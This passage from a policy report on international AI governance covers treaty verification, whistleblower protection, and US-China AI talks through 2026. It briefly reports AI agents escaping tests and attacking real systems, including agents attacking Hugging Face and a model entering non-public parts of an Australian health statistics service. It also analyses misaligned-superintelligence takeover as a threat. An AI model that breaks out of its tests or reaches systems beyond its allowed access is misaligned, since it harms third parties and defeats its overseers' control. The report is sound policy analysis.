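Estimates of how long the remaining work will take vary with the verification method. Alexander gives one to two years for the monitoring equipment in Plan A, while Scher and colleagues cite two to five years for good controls built into chips. Until a reliable method exists, Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require inspectors to stay on site and any chips they could not check to be switched off. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, gives a fairly optimistic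 assessment of what governments can verify now or soon, including the amount of compute, its location and how much of it goes into training.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People inside a secret project can reveal activity that satellites would miss. The draft treaty would allow them to report anonymously, void any contract that forbids reporting, and offer them and their families asylum. California and the European Union already protect some AI whistleblowers, but no treaty protects a Chinese or American engineer who reports a secret government project to a foreign inspector.

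The more employees a project has, the more likely it is that at least one will report it. If each employee had a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 92% with 500 employees and about 10% with 20. The 0.5% is invented, and may be much too high for a dictatorship. The Soviet biological weapons programme was huge, yet it kept most of its secrets for many years.

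The research rules would depend heavily on this kind of evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them and track where they work, though this would mean surveilling people who may have done nothing wrong. Even then, governments would probably miss a handful of researchers with ordinary computers and a new idea.

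Intelligence services would check everything else, using the satellites, informants and intercepted communications they already have. The draft treaty would forbid members to interfere with this work or hide sites from it. If an aluminium smelter used an unusual amount of power, for example, inspectors could visit to make sure it was not a data centre. The United States and China would each reach their own conclusions, because neither would rely on an international body alone.

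These methods do not have to catch every violation. In the worked example of two racing states, a chance of detection below one half was enough to deter cheating. Acting in time is harder, because a training run 500 times larger than the draft's limit would take about 58 days on 100,000 H100s. The other side would have to notice, confirm and respond within two months.

### Which dangers each design addresses

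| Design | Danger it addresses best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Misuse or loss of control, depending on the lines | Gradual disempowerment, which need not cross any line |
| Ban on superintelligence | Takeover by a superintelligence | Harm from less capable AI |
| 2025 draft treaty | Takeover, by stopping large training runs | Misuse of existing models, and automation with them |
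| Joint laboratory | Takeover caused by a race | Seizure of power by whoever controls the laboratory |
| End of chip production | Takeover, and automation that needs many chips | Misuse of models that run on ordinary computers |
| Global Compact | Misuse by terrorists, which all governments fear | Takeover, unless the leading states accept limits |
| Plan A | Takeover caused by a race | Gradual disempowerment |

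The main gap in these proposals is gradual disempowerment. Under the draft treaty, companies could go on replacing workers with the models they already had. Plan A would speed this up. In its scenario, AI soon becomes able to do most office jobs, and governments pay each citizen $25,000 in 2033 and the equivalent of $1.6 million two years later. People would be rich, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their labour, like the citizens who lost their leverage in the earlier example of a wealthy democracy. Under Plan A, the hope is that trustworthy AI advisers would help voters hold politicians to account. Krueger's plan would slow automation by limiting the number of chips, but it would also give up most of AI's benefits. An agreement aimed at disempowerment itself might instead protect human control over courts, armies and elections, and stop countries from weakening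 those protections to gain an advantage over each other.

The designs also differ in how much harm a corrupt authority could do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and collect chips in a few places, but argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up in control of a superintelligence. This argument works for a treaty that prevents superintelligence, since anyone who took control of its inspectorate would gain information and the power to switch chips off, but no superintelligence. It is weaker for a joint laboratory or Plan A, where the authority would also control the most capable AI. American and Chinese officials could watch each other, but that would not protect anyone else if the two governments colluded.

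Governments could accept these measures in stages. Scher and colleagues describe a path that starts with a joint declaration and research on verification. The United States and China would then set up secure channels between their AI officials, tell each other where their data centres are, and give notice of large training runs, before agreeing to any limits. Each side could check the other's list of data centres against its own satellite images and learn how honest the other was while the stakes were still low.

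## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Since 2023, governments have signed declarations on AI and created scientific bodies, and the United States and China have started talks. But no agreement limits how capable AI systems may be or lets one country inspect another's data centres.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed the scientific report that Bengio leads.

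At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety policies and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company for breaking its promise. Less than two years later, Anthropic, one of the 16, dropped its own commitment to pause. Governments at the summit agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks, but they set none at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

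As more countries have signed international statements on AI, the texts have focused less on catastrophe. About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, this time including the United States, endorsed a voluntary declaration that mostly concerned access to AI and its benefits.

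The summits also led nine countries and the European Union to form a network of AI safety institutes, whose staff have tested models together. The network is a modest start on common standards, but China is not a member.

### A convention and two UN bodies

In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Countries that ratify the treaty must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

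The Council of Europe's AI convention exempts much of what matters for existential risk. It does not cover defence, and countries need not apply it to work that protects their national security. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt too. Each country may either apply the treaty's rules to private companies or take other measures. Most of the treaty's duties might therefore not apply to a dangerous model in a military programme, or to one that a developer had not yet released. The United States signed under President Biden but is not bound unless it ratifies. China took no part in the drafting.

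In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies with wider membership and less power, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It asked the panel for evidence rather than policy recommendations and limited the panel's work to non-military uses of AI. In February 2026, the United States still voted against appointing the panel's 40 members.

The Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Under the General Assembly's resolution, such a meeting ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. Chatham House, a research institute in London, credits the UN with considerable effort but thinks no international body, including the UN, has made substantial progress on governing AI. One reason is that UN members decide by consensus, so the least willing governments tend to determine what is agreed.

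### Washington and Beijing start talking

Talks on AI between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, began badly. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that, according to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic.

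The United States had also sent technical experts to the talks, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used talks on climate. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

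One result came six months later, when Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is the clearest red line the two countries have drawn on AI, and probably one of the easiest to agree on, because neither was known to want machines to make that decision. Under the agreement, AI could still sort warning signals and recommend a response to a leader who has only minutes to decide. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to identify more precise red lines.

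Official talks devoted to AI then lapsed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

This time the trade negotiators took charge. Fudan CGAIG, a research centre on AI governance in Shanghai, thinks a practical reason was that the trade teams already met often and had a stable working relationship. It also expects the talks to lean towards trade-related matters such as export controls. The arrangement makes meetings easier to hold, but either side can also more easily use AI safety as leverage in tariff disputes.

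### The September agreement

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry described the AI part of their trade talks as the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit, and each government then published a list of what the leaders had agreed. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

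| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

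The American and Chinese texts are the same in substance but use different terms. The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept the ordinary term. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so its use does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense. This could cause confusion if the two countries ever discuss a ban on superintelligence, because in the American vocabulary that would cover chatbots.

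Neither text defines an incident. At the New York talks, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is only partly apt because those responsible for an AI incident, unlike a president who launches a missile, may not know it has happened. In July, OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

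Suppose that an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese electricity supplier. The company would first have to notice the break-in and then tell its government. State laws on reporting such incidents might not cover a break-in that injured nobody, and California's allows up to 15 days. Officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. By that time, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to an American data centre and taken it for a deliberate attack. Chinese officials could still use the channel to ask what had happened, and American officials could find out. But a warning would arrive early only if companies monitored their agents and had to report incidents quickly.

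Calls between governments in a crisis also depend on the other side answering. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Shenzhen and Miami

It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, China's foreign ministry referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. As of 17 November, the two governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi talked about AI two days later in Shenzhen, at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies, and either government could count that as the promised session.

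There is no public sign that the incident channel is working either. Bessent said in November that the countries were still setting it up. They had not disclosed who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

In a speech on 10 November, before Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have been a step towards common standards. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention either topic.

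At the summit on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. Xi called on the United States and China to coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

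Bessent announced the main result in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in three ways that differ in scope. Humans should be involved in "any military decisions", AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human. Under the last version, a general could order an operation and leave every later choice of target to machines. A published text would clarify which version the leaders meant, but so far the main evidence is Bessent's description.

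Even the narrow version goes further than the 2024 nuclear agreement. This version could reduce the danger of accidental war and, if armies kept to it, preserve some of the leverage that soldiers have over their rulers. It would not affect the AI systems that companies train.

The next opportunity is the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports Trump's statement that Xi will attend, which would be their fourth meeting this year. They will probably spend much of their time on the tariff cuts left unfinished in Shenzhen. A broader AI agreement in Miami looks unlikely. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the official themes, but as a technology to support, and Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20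 not to govern AI.

### How strong these agreements are

| Agreement | Degree of international action | Binding? | How others would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration (2023) | Sharing information | No | There is almost nothing to breach |
| Seoul company promises (2024) | Common standards | No | By reading the companies' own policies |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Common standards | Yes, on countries that ratify | Mainly from members' reports |
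| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Red line | No | Perhaps only in a war |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Sharing information | No | There is almost nothing to breach |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | Sharing information | No | By discovering an incident the other side hid |
| Human involvement in major military action (2026) | Red line | No published commitment | Perhaps only in a war |

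Nothing in the table reaches the two strongest degrees, which are verified limits on development and a joint institution with powers of its own. The red lines rank above the rest, but this is a little misleading, because governments gave up so little that they could draw them without first agreeing on standards or inspections. They would give up far more by promising not to train a more capable model, and each would want proof that the other was keeping the promise.

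The record is also short. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty took 12 years to go from first proposal to entry into force, and the first AI summit was three years ago. The direction of American policy should worry supporters of a treaty more. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, welcomed the September dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

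### Chips as an obstacle and a bargaining chip

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

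Experts disagree about how chip export controls affect safety talks. In Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, the consultant Paul Triolo argues that publicly presenting Chinese progress as illicit makes technical discussions harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks the United States should consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact.

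The events of November give Triolo's view only limited support. The new controls did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, or the agreement on military decisions that Bessent reported afterwards. But a dispute can make talks less productive without ending them. A Chinese official who believes that Washington wants to hold China back permanently has good reason to see a proposal to slow down together as a way to keep China behind.

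Mallaby's trade also depends on what China wants to buy. The most advanced chip that Nvidia may sell there under licence is the H200, a second-tier model, and Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own. If he is right, the United States would gain very little by offering more H200s and would have to offer better chips. Those would shrink the American lead as soon as they arrived, while a Chinese promise on safety would be hard to check. An exchange in stages would be less risky, with each delivery going to data centres that inspectors can visit.

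### Does agreement have to wait for a crisis?

Chatham House argues in detail that structural barriers make advance coordination unlikely, and that lasting rules may emerge only once a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation.

The biggest barrier is the position of the two leading powers. The United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights and training methods. Each also hopes that superintelligence would give it an advantage no rival could match.

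Other barriers would remain even if the two governments changed their minds. International bodies have little power to enforce anything. Governments depend on companies for information about their models and struggle to compete with them for expert staff. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies will invest $527 billion in 2026, while the EU allocated €1 billion to carrying out its AI Act. Countries also increasingly disagree about basic facts and whom to trust to establish them, so they could argue over whether anyone had broken an agreement.

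National regulation can substitute for a treaty only if the danger comes from a country's own developers, and no American law can slow down a Chinese developer. The comparison of budgets proves less than it seems to, because inspecting an industry costs far less than building it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, runs on a few hundred million euros a year. The objection to inspections is more serious. Engineers are working on ways to check what chips compute without revealing a model's weights, but no rival governments have tried them on each other.

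The timing of the US-China talks counts slightly against the crisis theory. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in May, two months before OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government discovered that AI agents had attacked real systems. Fear of what AI might do was apparently enough to start talks, but it has not yet been enough to produce any limits.

If Chatham House is right, the consequences depend on the kind of danger. Governments could survive a serious cyberattack and learn from it, much as the 1962 Cuban missile crisis led to the first hotline between Washington and Moscow. A takeover by a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Gradual disempowerment might never produce an event that anyone would call a crisis.

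### The case for an opening

More hopeful observers point to a change in China. Chinese officials reportedly treated runaway AI as an academic subject, but two years later the official newspaper People's Daily called AI safety risks "increasingly apparent" and described them as a challenge China shares with the United States. This was right before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

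Some Chinese experts had already called for cooperation. According to aisafetychina, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for official talks to resume, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Tsinghua CISS says the two countries are beginning to agree that AI safety is important, partly because the heads of leading AI developers in both countries have begun to speak more openly about it.

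None of these statements is a policy. China would also have reason to favour joint caution even if it did not fear the race, because a slowdown could give it time to catch up. Still, in a trust dilemma, any sign that the other side also fears the race makes restraint easier.

AI may also give rivals more common interests than nuclear weapons did. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* observes that arms control dealt mainly with threats between states, while AI also brings dangers from terrorists and misaligned systems. Two governments that distrust each other can both want to prevent these dangers. Asialink also notes that, unlike in the Cold War negotiations, many private companies drive American AI development and experts disagree widely about how far and how fast the technology will go.

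Hopeful observers therefore tend to recommend small steps. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. Four summits in a year can create momentum, but agencies would still have to work out the test procedures.

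### Two countries or two hundred

A deal between two countries is easier to reach than a global one. If each government independently had an 80% chance of accepting a proposed text, two governments would both accept it 64% of the time, and twenty would all accept it about 1% of the time. The 80% is hypothetical, and real negotiators change a text until everyone accepts it, but those changes are how agreements among many countries lose their content. A deal between the United States and China would also include most of the developers that a limit would need to cover.

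Such a deal would still leave gaps. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make equipment or parts that advanced AI chips depend on, so controlling the supply requires their help. Developers could move to countries outside the agreement, and models that anyone can download are already widespread. People in other countries also bear the risk. EconoTimes reports that in June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a service that publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Australia would not have learned of the incident through a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

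Many of these countries have other priorities. Chatham House finds that governments in the Global South mostly want access to computing power, data and AI infrastructure, and that middle powers are reluctant to support strict rules because they fear losing access to the best models. The European Union has shifted its emphasis from safety towards competitiveness.

The two leading powers are competing for these countries' support. China agreed to AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times. In November a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. The spokeswoman replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

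This competition could split countries into two blocs with separate rules, chips and models. It also suggests what a wider agreement would have to offer countries without frontier developers. They have little to give up, but they could refuse to host a banned project or sell it equipment. In return, most would want reliable access to AI and a say in the rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar bargain over civilian nuclear technology, and many of its members still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side.
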